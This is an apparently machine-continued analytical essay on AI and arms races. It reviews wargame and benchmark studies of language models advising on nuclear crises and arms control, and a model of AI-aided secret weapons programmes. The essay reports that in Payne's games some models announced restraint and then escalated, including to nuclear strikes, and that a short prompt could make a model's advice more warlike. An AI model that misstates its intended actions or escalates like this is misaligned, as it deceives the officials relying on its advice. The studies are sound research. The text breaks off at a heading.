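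AI could also give governments better advice about their rivals than people have given them. During the missile gap, the Air Force stood to gain from its high estimates of Soviet forces. An AI system without that interest might have given more weight to the lack of any sign of construction, but it might equally have learned the Air Force's assumptions from the Air Force's reports. Better estimates help only if a government is prepared to buy fewer weapons because of them. In 1961, Robert McNamara asked for more missiles despite a much more accurate estimate.

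AI 2027 says that an arrangement like Consensus-1 would be possible if researchers had already solved the problem of aligning very capable systems, but that it is impossible today. In the meantime, AI might help treaty negotiators find inspection methods that reveal little, like the sensor at the missile plant gate under the INF Treaty. This would help only governments that already wanted a deal.

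### How the authors have revised their forecasts

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times since it published the scenario. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the speed in the scenario. Their medians for the same milestone ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

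On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of AI. From this, the forecasters calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. In August, they had put the chance of this below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They all now expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, a company will probably be able to replace its human AI researchers entirely. They want the industry to pause or slow down, and governments to follow with an international agreement of the kind the forecasters had already proposed.

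Such a large change in three months suggests that the dates are still very uncertain, though the latest evidence points towards earlier ones. The scenario's military build-up depends on robots being able to double their output in a year and on generals letting software plan the factories, but the new forecasts cover only AI research and office work. Faster progress may still force armies to decide how much to delegate before they have learned to test what they are buying.

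### The four questions

American officials hoped that AI would help them buy suitable equipment sooner and with less work. In AI 2027, both governments also feared that the other's AI would produce weapons they could not match.

A rival can see much of what a state buys, but not the AI advice behind those purchases. The Pentagon has publicly described some of its purchasing tools, while outsiders know little about China's. Neither the state nor its rival can yet reliably predict what an advanced AI system would do in a crisis.

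Weapons that need new factories or specialised parts still take years to produce, so drafting contracts faster makes little difference to how long a rival has to respond. Software can take only weeks or days to produce. In the AI 2027 scenario, the advantage could shift within months.

People did the planning in the American programmes and used AI to rank products and draft documents. In AI 2027, AI systems do nearly all the planning, including assessing the enemy, and people approve the results.

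## Experiments with language models as advisers on arming and arms control

A language model is an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text. Governments that already use AI to rank radars and draft contracts could also ask a language model whether to build a weapon or sign a treaty. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those promises still allow a model to write the assessments and lists of options that decision-makers receive. Since 2024, several research teams have used simulations to test what advice models would give.

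### Simulated nations that kept arming

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. Eight simulated nations, loosely based on real ones and named after colours, interacted for 14 days. Each day a language model chose each nation's actions from 27 options, which ranged from trade talks and disarmament to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, and in each run a single model played all eight nations.

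In the neutral version, no nation had attacked another when the simulation began. The nations' military capacity still rose steadily under every model, even though they could disarm and the rules rewarded disarmament with gains such as political stability. Rivera and colleagues suspect that the models equated military spending with security. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat occasionally launched nuclear strikes, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did.

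Rivera and colleagues describe this as an arms race, but the evidence for that is incomplete. Military capacity would also rise everywhere if each nation bought weapons every day regardless of what its neighbours did, and that would not meet Huntington's definition of an arms race. The neutral version wasn't entirely neutral, because the researchers had given some nations the goal of overturning the existing order. The models are also long out of date.

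*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws on the experiment to argue that if two states relied on such models for their decisions, nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement between them. This claim is too strong, because the states could still count each other's silos by satellite, whatever the models recommended. But a model prone to escalation could still do harm by treating ambiguous activity as a violation, or by advising against signing an agreement at all.

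### Whether to build and whether to sign

Jensen and colleagues asked models directly about arms control. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems for the American government. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 were about how far a state should escalate in a crisis, 25 about whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons, 25 about whether it should cooperate with an agreement to limit them, and 25 about how strongly it should act against another state's nuclear programme.

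The researchers produced 9,514 prompts (the texts given to a model) by filling in different countries and adding sentences to the scenarios. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, shuffling the order of the possible answers, and collected about 380,000 responses.

| Model | Advised acquiring nuclear weapons | Declined arms-control cooperation | Chose a nuclear threat or strike in a crisis |
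|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 1.0% | 72% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 69% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 54% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.1% | 53% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.9% | 52% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.9% | 48% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 44% | 15% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0% | 41% | 8% |

The models advised against acquiring nuclear weapons in 99 to 100% of their answers. The question concerned countries such as Japan, Germany and Iran, which have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire the weapons, so a model could easily answer by citing the law. The result therefore doesn't establish a strong preference for restraint, or show how the same models would have advised Truman, who already had nuclear weapons, about the hydrogen bomb.

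On arms control, the same models were much less cooperative. GLM declined to cooperate in 72% of its answers and Gemini in 69%, while GPT declined in 44%. A model's caution in a crisis was a poor predictor of its advice on treaties. Claude never recommended using nuclear weapons, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

One possible explanation is that the models tend to favour the existing situation, in which states without nuclear weapons stay without them and states that have them keep their freedom of action. On average, the models advised nuclear-armed states to decline cooperation in 59 to 82% of answers, but gave Brazil, Germany and Japan that advice in only about 30%. However, these countries did not all appear in the same scenarios. All eight models advised South Korea to decline every time, probably because of the particular scenarios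 it appeared in.

No people answered the same questions, so the benchmark can't show whether the models are more or less willing to sign than a diplomat or a general would be. Jensen and colleagues also did not label any answers as correct, since experts disagree about such decisions, and a refusal to sign may sometimes have been good advice.

### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

The refusal rates may be high partly because the question allowed only two answers, to cooperate or not. Governments usually have other options, such as the conditional pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed in 1949. An adviser who favoured that pledge would have found neither answer satisfactory.

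To find out what the fixed answers left out, the researchers repeated a small sample of the questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, and asked any model that chose it what it would recommend instead. On arms control, the models chose it in 14 of 24 responses. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which is a sensible reply in an assurance game. When they could only answer no or an unconditional yes, some of these models may have rejected a deal they would have accepted with conditions.

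This check covered only a few scenarios, and a model that cooperated conditionally could still set conditions that the other side was almost certain to reject, as the United States did in 1970 with its proposed ban on MIRVs. The refusal rates probably overstate the models' opposition to arms control, but it is hard to say by how much.

The wording of the questions may also have mattered. In one example that Jensen and colleagues print, environmental and public health activists are pressing a nuclear-armed state to join a treaty banning nuclear tests. The question includes an added warning that joining might give rivals a long-term advantage. In the answer in favour of joining, the reason is domestic pressure, and the scenario omits whether anyone could detect a secret test. Fermi and Rabi's case for a pledge depended on detection, so the question leaves out the best argument for signing.

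In the printed example about acquiring nuclear weapons, some officials object in the added sentence that this would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In both examples, the additions favoured the answers that models tended to give. Every prompt on these two subjects included such an addition, so the researchers could not measure its effect. They could do so for the crisis scenarios, where added sentences about threats to national survival and nuclear strikes changed the share of nuclear answers by at most eight percentage points. If the effect was similar on arms control, the additions would account for only a small part of the gap between the two sets of answers.

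It also can't explain why GLM declined so much more often than GPT, since both answered the same questions. The smaller differences in the table deserve less weight. On arms control, only 10 of the 28 pairs of models differed by more than chance would easily explain.

### Asking the same question again

On arms control, the models gave the same answer in all five runs for 65% of prompts. Choosing at random between two answers would have produced this agreement about 6% of the time, so the answers were far from random. But for roughly a third of the prompts, an official who asked again could have received the opposite advice about whether to cooperate. Gemini was the most consistent model, with complete agreement on 86% of prompts, compared with only about half for ERNIE and Llama.

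Answers varied more in the crisis scenarios. All five runs agreed for only 43% of prompts, though there were five options instead of two. For 24% of prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Human experts might be inconsistent too, but nobody has measured that on these scenarios.

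The order of the options also affected the answers. On arms control, Llama chose the second option 65% of the time, and GPT and Qwen did so more than 60% of the time. Shuffling the options largely removes this effect from the averages, but an official who asks once will see only one order. With some models, an official could make a recommendation of restraint less likely by listing it first.

### Which country is asking

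The models' advice depended on which country they were advising. In crises, they chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States, on average. They told the United States to decline arms control in 60% of answers, China in 63%, Russia in 65% and North Korea in 82%. Individual models differed widely. GLM told the United States to decline in 77% of its answers and China in 92%, while GPT did so in close to 50% for both.

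This could matter if rival governments consulted the same model. If Washington and Beijing both asked GLM about an agreement and the two answers were independent, it would advise both to cooperate only about 2% of the time (0.23 × 0.08). For GPT the figure would be about 25%. The answers probably aren't independent, since a model may recommend the same agreements to both countries. But even if they overlapped as much as possible, GLM would advise both to cooperate only 8% of the time.

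Not all of these differences are bias, because states have different interests and policies, which a good human adviser would also consider. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In the follow-up check, a quarter of the responses about China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

The language of the question can also change the advice. In Touchent (2026), *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, nine models played one of two fictional countries competing for a resource, and only the country they played had nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. The benchmark used only English prompts. An American analyst who tested a Chinese model in English might therefore learn little about the advice it gives to Chinese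 officials.

### How well models predict each other

If rival states used models to assess each other, the models' accuracy in predicting the other side's actions would matter. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested this with three models in 21 simulated crises between two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the other's next move. They then announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but did not show the models these values.

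| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts within 50 points of the rival's action | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Own actions within 50 points of what it announced | 72% | 75% | 50% |

These figures overstate the forecasts' accuracy. The non-nuclear actions are close together on the scale, with comprehensive sanctions at 30 points and a full-scale conventional assault at 80. A model that predicted sanctions would therefore count as accurate even if its rival launched a full-scale assault. Nuclear actions are further apart, so the same margin is stricter for them.

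Claude did roughly what it had announced in 84% of its less serious moves, but in the middle of the scale, which includes nuclear threats and limited nuclear strikes, it went further than announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see its recent record but did not adjust.

This complicates Jervis's suggestion to break a large bargain into small ones. A rival's record of keeping small promises may be weak evidence that it will keep a large one, particularly if it is trying to build a reputation it can exploit later.

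GPT-5.2 escalated further when it faced a deadline. Its highest move in a typical game with a deadline was to threaten cities, compared with deploying nuclear weapons near the front in games without one. In one game it mostly showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered several nuclear strikes on the last turn. Gemini had forecast an all-out conventional war. A rule that simulated accidents then turned the strikes into full nuclear war. Deadlines may not have been the only cause, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, and in some of them the players were told that defeat meant destruction.

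In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play a repeated game in which each side could attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The outcomes were ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma. When the models did not know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in war. When they knew it would last ten rounds, every game did.

The reasoning behind this is called backward induction. In the tenth round there is no future cooperation to protect, so each side should attack. Both sides can foresee this, so there is nothing to protect in the ninth round either, and the same argument applies back to the first. Some models wrote out this reasoning before attacking. Real governments don't always follow it. The United States and Russia both said they were keeping to New START's limits in its final years, although they knew when it would expire.

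Messages between the players reduced the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 42.5%, even though promises weren't binding. The models differed greatly. Across all versions of the game, 96% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with about a third of those played by Anthropic's Sonnet. Attacking is the best choice in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so GPT-5's behaviour isn't necessarily a mistake. But to predict whether a rival would hold back, a state would need to know which model the rival was using.

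### When credible threats speed up conflict

Deterrence theorists usually expect a crisis to be more stable when each side believes the other's threats. Payne argues that credibility can also speed up a conflict. When Claude played against itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, but they reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and the game ended by turn 7.

Credibility makes a rival's next move easier to predict, which helps keep the peace only if that move is peaceful. A player that expects its opponent to escalate has reason to escalate first. A player that expects restraint can safely hold back, but it can also exploit that restraint. This happened to GPT-5.2 in games without a deadline, where its opponents trusted it to show restraint, pushed harder and won.

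For arms control, this means that a state must prove it keeps its word and also convince its rival that it has promised to hold back and will respond if the rival cheats.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that it operated in these games is weak because it comes mainly from one game per model, played against a copy of itself. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, and their game lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. Two copies of Gemini had low credibility and reached the nuclear level on the first turn. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to establish all of the findings with statistical confidence.

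The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that escalated more usually gained territory, and one side's gain was the other's loss, so the two could not both do better by holding back. One scenario told the players that whoever struck first would probably survive. No real lives or countries were at stake either. These conditions make it less surprising that 95% of games included a tactical nuclear strike and that no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions.

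Different rules can produce calmer results. War on the Rocks describes a game in which two nuclear-armed states had a long-standing border dispute and the AI players set their own aims. They avoided war, and did so again after the researchers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that crisis games played by language models provide evidence about the models but not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. It also suggests that models might escalate because the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less written about how to back down or accept defeat. Another possible reason is that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private.

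If Panda and Reddie are right, models might systematically overestimate how aggressive other states are. Human analysts made a similar mistake when they believed Khrushchev's boasts about missiles, and they needed satellite photographs to correct it. A model trained mainly on public statements would need similar evidence to correct its estimates.

### Changing the advice with a few words

It may be fairly easy to make models less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model. They scored each nation's actions by how much they escalated the conflict, and tested two kinds of change that an official without technical training could make.

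Reducing the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Prompting the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57%, and it stopped using nuclear weapons altogether. Adding a summary of research on escalation to the prompt cut the score by only 8%. Some escalation remained under every treatment.

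Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to call for restrictions on language models in national security work, since governments will use them anyway and simple precautions help. The precautions seem worth taking, but they tested only one small model and didn't measure whether the simulated nations achieved their other aims, so a nation that surrendered everything could score well on escalation. Lowering the temperature also mostly makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is good.

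If a short instruction can make a model more peaceful, another could probably make it more warlike. An official who wanted more missiles could ask the model to consider the dangers of weakness before it answered. A rival would also find the advice harder to assess, because even with an exact copy of the model, it would need to know the instructions and secret documents that the other government had given the model. Few governments would reveal those, so the transparency–security trade-off would apply to the prompt as well as to the model.

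The same flexibility could help a government that wanted restraint. It could ask a model to look, as Fermi and Rabi did, for an agreement that both sides could check, instead of asking whether to accept or reject one. The 14 proposals for conditional cooperation suggest that models can at least begin to do this. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so a government would have to repeat the tests on the system it meant to use, with its own instructions and documents.

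### The four questions

In Payne's games, escalating usually won territory, and in Chupilkin's, a side did best by attacking while the other did nothing. The benchmark's scenarios left the models to weigh the gains from arming.

The players in Payne's games could see what their opponents had recently announced and done, but not their private reasoning. A real government with a copy of a rival's model could test it, but would rarely know what instructions the rival had given it.

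Both sides moved at the same time in Payne's games, so a player could respond to a surprise only on the next turn, if there was one. In Chupilkin's games, an attack ended the game, so the other side could not respond.

Researchers wrote the rules and the lists of options that the models used for planning. In the benchmark's main test of arms control, the list did not include conditional cooperation.

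## Nuclear weapons programmes helped by AI, and AI that detects them

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the civilian nuclear sites of nearly all the others to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The arrangement works only while governments believe that outsiders would discover a secret programme in time. AI could help a state hide such a programme, or help inspectors and intelligence agencies find it. Public evidence of both uses is modest, and the most alarming figures come from a model in which most of the inputs are assumptions.

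### Why secret programmes come to light

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a state usually has to make itself. Enriching uranium typically takes halls of centrifuges. Plutonium is made in a reactor and must then be separated from the spent fuel in a chemical plant. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) notes that these activities produce detectable emissions or need large, visible buildings. The equipment is also specialised, so states have often bought it abroad through middlemen, who leave invoices and shipping records. Monitoring has concentrated on the material because turning it into a weapon can be done in small, scattered laboratories and is much harder to observe.

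Before 1991, inspectors concentrated on sites governments had declared, and they largely missed Iraq's nuclear programme. Many states later accepted an Additional Protocol that gives the IAEA wider access. Iran's undeclared enrichment plant became public in 2002, and Israel destroyed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which needed no enrichment plants or reactors, stayed mostly hidden for nearly eighteen years.

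### Which signs AI might weaken

AI could replace some of the experienced specialists that a weapons programme needs by supplying knowledge that engineers otherwise gain through years of practice. Better simulations could also replace some tests. Together with 3D printing, AI might let a state make parts that it would once have imported, leaving fewer purchases to trace. The state can also use AI to forge documents for the remaining purchases. AI is much less useful for hiding the plants that produce fissile material.

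Nobody needs to develop AI specifically for nuclear weapons programmes. Companies train general models to be good at mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for those abilities, and a weapons programme could use them too.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery doubts that AI will help nuclear programmes much, because states have often struggled to absorb new technology into them. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is so common that most states already have people who can use it, and they compare those people to the drone racers who formed the core of Ukraine's military drone force. The comparison is a little generous, because a racing drone is already close to a military one, while someone who uses a language model well may never have worked with uranium.

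### A model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog give one score, *P*, to the technologies that help a state build a bomb unnoticed, and another, *D*, to those that help outsiders detect it. The difference is their Relative Advantage Index:

RAI = *P* − *D*.

They set *P* at 20 and *D* at 50 in 2025, so the index starts at −30. The scores have no units. The chance of detecting a programme is

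0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI)).

The chance of detection is 98% when detection leads by ten points, 55% when the scores are equal, and 12% when concealment leads by ten points. It never drops below 10%, because Allison and Herzog assume that a secret can always leak. Nearly all of the change happens close to the point where *P* overtakes *D*.

*P* follows an S-shaped curve, growing quickly at first and then levelling off at 120. After *t* years it is

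*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*)),

where *g* sets the speed. In the "limited AI" scenario, models level off at about the standard of a capable graduate student. In the "transformative AI" scenario, AI speeds up its own development, and *P* approaches its ceiling by the third year. A "disruptive AI" scenario lies in between.

Detection (*D*) improves in steps, because governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis. *D* normally rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. In a "moonshot" version, governments invest early, and *D* rises by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. States attempt a secret programme once every 20 years on average (a rate of 0.05 a year). An "opportunistic" version lets that rate rise up to fourfold when concealment is far ahead of detection.

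The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| | Limited AI | Disruptive AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time used to set *g* | 36 months | 25 months | 7 months |
| Normal detection | 16% | 23% | 33% |
| Moonshot detection | 0.3% | 12% | 32% |
| Normal detection, opportunistic states | 16% | 30% | 76% |
| Moonshot detection, opportunistic states | 0.3% | 12% | 59% |

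Simple arithmetic nearly reproduces the results for normal detection. Once *P* overtakes *D*, about 90% of attempts go undetected, so the expected number of undetected attempts is roughly the remaining years × 0.05 × 0.9. With limited AI, *P* overtakes *D* after 6.3 years, and the remaining 3.7 years give 0.17 attempts. With transformative AI, it does so after 1.1 years, and the remaining 8.9 years give 0.40. Allison and Herzog report the same two figures. If the expected number is *R*, the chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−*R*), so 0.40 gives a 33% chance.

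The results therefore depend almost entirely on when the scores cross and how often states try, and Allison and Herzog have little data on either. The seven-month doubling time describes some general AI capabilities, but nobody has measured how quickly states are getting better at hiding an enrichment plant. The attempt rate has slightly more support, since investigators have uncovered two secret programmes that began after 1991, about 0.06 a year, but that count excludes undiscovered programmes. The increase from 33% to 76% comes from the assumption about opportunism, which Allison and Herzog say is based on plausibility rather than precedent.

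The ceiling of 120 matters most. It stands for the physical limits on a weapons programme, such as the need for material, yet it is twice the highest value *D* reaches with normal detection. Allison and Herzog tried ceilings from 100 to 140. With a ceiling of 45, just below today's detection score, the same equations give a chance of less than 1% even with transformative AI. So the model can't show that AI will overcome the physical limits, because Allison and Herzog assumed that it could.

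Some of the other results are also fragile. The near-zero risk with limited AI and moonshot detection depends on ending the analysis at ten years, because *P* overtakes *D* about four months later. Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their equations allow a reduction of only about 6%.

The index is intended as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and it is useful for that. The early upgrades delay the crossing by about four years with limited AI, but by only four months with transformative AI. If concealment improved that fast, better sensors would achieve little, and governments would have to restrict the tools or give states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

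### What North Korea has done with AI

The best-documented use of AI by a state with a nuclear weapons programme is to raise money. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how North Korea sends out thousands of computer specialists who work remotely for foreign companies under false identities. Each can earn up to $300,000 a year. An American went to prison for helping such workers get jobs at 309 companies. As governments began warning employers, the workers started using AI to write CVs and cover letters, invent online personas and disguise their faces in live video interviews.

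Arnold's summary also says that Iran is using AI to evade sanctions. But the Iranian cases in the study involve cryptocurrency, middlemen and mislabelled cargo, and none of them clearly involves AI.

Much of the rest is forecast, about what AI "could" do. Arnold expects AI to produce convincing shipping papers in bulk and manage networks of shell companies. Eventually, AI agents might run whole evasion schemes, even after police arrest the people behind them. These fears are reasonable, but in June 2025 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, called the evidence on AI "too nascent to draw conclusions". Arnold finished the research that November, so use may have grown since.

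Fake job applicants can earn money for a weapons programme, but they don't make its plants harder to detect. Forged papers for imported equipment would weaken detection more directly. Even there, AI may not be the main problem, because smugglers have little need for better forgeries where nobody checks the papers. According to RUSI's *Beware the Robots*, the task force judged that only 16% of the countries it assessed were effectively applying its rules on financing such programmes. The UN panel that had documented North Korea's methods since 2009 also lost its mandate in 2024, when Russia vetoed its renewal.

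### Trade records, satellites and cameras

Investigators can use AI on the same paperwork. In a two-year pilot around 2021, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), two American non-profits, applied machine learning to public trade data. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* reports that the software picked out 50 new leads from more than four million records. Automating data preparation also helped analysts find twice as many potentially high-risk companies and people as earlier manual work had. During the study, the US government added at least ten of those identified to an export control list.

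Those ten listings are good evidence that the method finds real suspects. NTI also suggests that evading detection may one day be impossible, but the pilot can't support that, because nobody knows how many smugglers were in the four million records or how many the software missed. A state that made more of its own parts would also leave fewer records to search.

Analysts can search satellite images for the plants themselves. Commercial companies now photograph much of the world daily, and heat sensors may reveal a working reactor or enrichment plant. AI can sort the images, but Allison and Herzog say that detection without human analysts remains difficult, partly because states disguise their sites. The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).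 That is fewer than eight a day worldwide, so analysts still need other clues about where to look.

AI has most clearly reduced inspectors' work in reviewing surveillance video. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority, must check footage recorded at nuclear sites between their visits. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that a new AI tool cut the events needing close review at one monitoring point from 700 to 11 over six months. The centre, which developed the tool for the European Commission, says it still catches everything that matters but gives no figures for missed events. Rocha, Ruuska and colleagues, who include IAEA staff, describe the software and explain that such footage is hard for machine learning, partly because no pre-trained models exist for it. In the United States, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues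 have tried general-purpose image models on the same problem in *FatCat* (2026).

The IAEA already uses AI to review footage and pick out relevant public information. According to the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the summary of a 2025 workshop, AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about whether a state is complying. That rule seems wise, because a government accused of building a bomb will want evidence that people can explain.

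The IAEA had nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in 2025. They are at sites that states have declared, so faster review of the footage makes it easier to catch someone removing material from a known plant. Faster review can help find a secret plant only indirectly, by giving inspectors more time to look for one. The IAEA also depends on outside support for new tools. Its list of priorities for raising resources, *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, includes AI analysis, which fits Allison and Herzog's view that detection advances more slowly than commercial technology.

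### When a clean report no longer reassures

A state can react to a loss of confidence in detection even if its rival has no secret programme. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival has one, and a search then finds nothing. If the search would have caught nine programmes in ten, the government should now put the chance at about 6%. It should put the chance at 25% if the search would have caught half of them, and at 37.5% if it would have caught only one in ten.

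By the two-thirds threshold of the assurance game, the government should hold back only if its suspicion is no higher than 33%. Restraint is the better choice here if a search catches half of all programmes, but not if it catches a tenth, even though the rival's behaviour is the same in both cases. A government might even decide against restraint because of exaggerated reports about what AI can hide.

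A state that suspects a rival of building a nuclear bomb could *hedge*, which means building a legal civilian nuclear programme that would let it make a bomb quickly if it later decided to. It could also start its own weapons programme, or attack the suspected sites before the rival finishes. Each response would give other states more reason to arm. Even hedging would do so, because an enrichment plant built as insurance looks much like one built for a weapon.

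Better detection can also be dangerous if it arrives suddenly. Allison and Herzog point out that a state expecting its secret programme to be exposed might abandon it, but might also race to finish the bomb.

Iran is an example of what can happen when inspectors lose track of nuclear material, although AI had no known part in it. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its inspection agreement and that the agency could not verify that all nuclear material was accounted for. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on June 22. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026.

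By June 2026 the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Before the first attacks, it had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The agency also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant that Iran had declared, which inspectors had planned to visit on the day the first attacks began.

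Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its enriched uranium. An image from just before the 2025 war showed a truck carrying 18 blue containers into a tunnel there. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the containers were probably still inside, but called this a best estimate, in an Associated Press interview that América TeVé published as *El uranio enriquecido iraní podría seguir en Isfahán*. AI could search such images faster, but the images would still not show what is inside the tunnel.

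President Donald Trump said a main reason for the 2026 war was to prevent an Iranian bomb, though he maintained that the 2025 strikes had destroyed the programme. Uncertainty was not the only cause of either war, since the governments had been enemies for decades and inspectors were still in Iran when the first began. But the attacks left outsiders knowing much less about the programme. According to Arab News, Grossi said in late June 2026 that inspectors would return to Iranian sites, while Tehran said they would return only after a final deal.

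### Materials and plants as the bottleneck

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, argues that AI has not removed the main obstacles to building a nuclear bomb. AI cannot produce weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, and a design that works in a simulation can fail when built. Specialists rely on skills that nobody has fully written down, and the most useful data for training an AI model on nuclear weapons are secret. Experts told Bajema and Zarka that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers.

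The paper reports a survey of specialists, mostly from the United States and allied countries, of whom between 20 and 42 answered each question about nuclear weapons. The respondents broadly saw AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser", which would help states with existing expertise much more than beginners. The survey gathered informed opinions and did not measure AI's effect. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the paper's warnings about unreliable answers are now less persuasive than its points about uranium and industrial plants.

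Bajema and Zarka add that governments must also want the weapons. A country that could build a bomb more easily might still see no use for one. The language models in the previous section's benchmark advised against acquiring nuclear weapons in nearly every answer, but a state that had already decided to build a bomb would ask for help with the engineering, not for advice on whether to build it.

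The two papers disagree less than their tone suggests. Bajema and Zarka concede that AI combined with 3D printing and robotics could shorten a programme, shrink its buildings and help it avoid detection. Allison and Herzog accept that materials and physics set limits. They differ mainly on how soon those limits would stop a state that had good AI. The ceiling in the model depends on the answer, which neither a survey nor an assumed number can provide. Evidence that a state had made much smaller enrichment plants work would be more informative than another test of what a language model knows.

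For now, the bottleneck argument is fairly convincing for a state that would have to build its plants from nothing. It is weaker for one that already has enriched uranium, because outsiders have always struggled to detect the remaining work. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced countries that know how to make the material but have not built weapons. AI might save such a country some time, and its neighbours might worry about that even if it never tried.

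### The four questions

A state that secretly built a nuclear weapon could hope to deter stronger enemies or threaten weaker ones. Its neighbours feared facing it without a bomb of their own.

Outsiders could often find large plants and trace foreign purchases but could see little of the work on the weapon itself. After June 2025, they could not say with confidence where Iran's enriched uranium was.

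Rivals would usually have years to respond to a state that first had to build plants, but much less time if the state already had highly enriched uranium. AI might shorten that time further.

In the documented cases, people made the plans and used AI for tasks such as writing false CVs or sorting surveillance footage. Allison and Herzog's model assumes a rate at which states try to build a bomb and does not represent the planners.

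## Proposals to limit frontier AI between rival states

*Frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, is mostly a civilian product. Companies sell the same models to programmers, law firms and armies. Some researchers still want the United States and China to limit each other's frontier AI before either has a system the other could not counter. No government has accepted such a limit, and the new US–Chinese dialogue on AI does not include one. The proposals differ mainly in how much each side would need to learn about the other.

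### Why AI might be decisive

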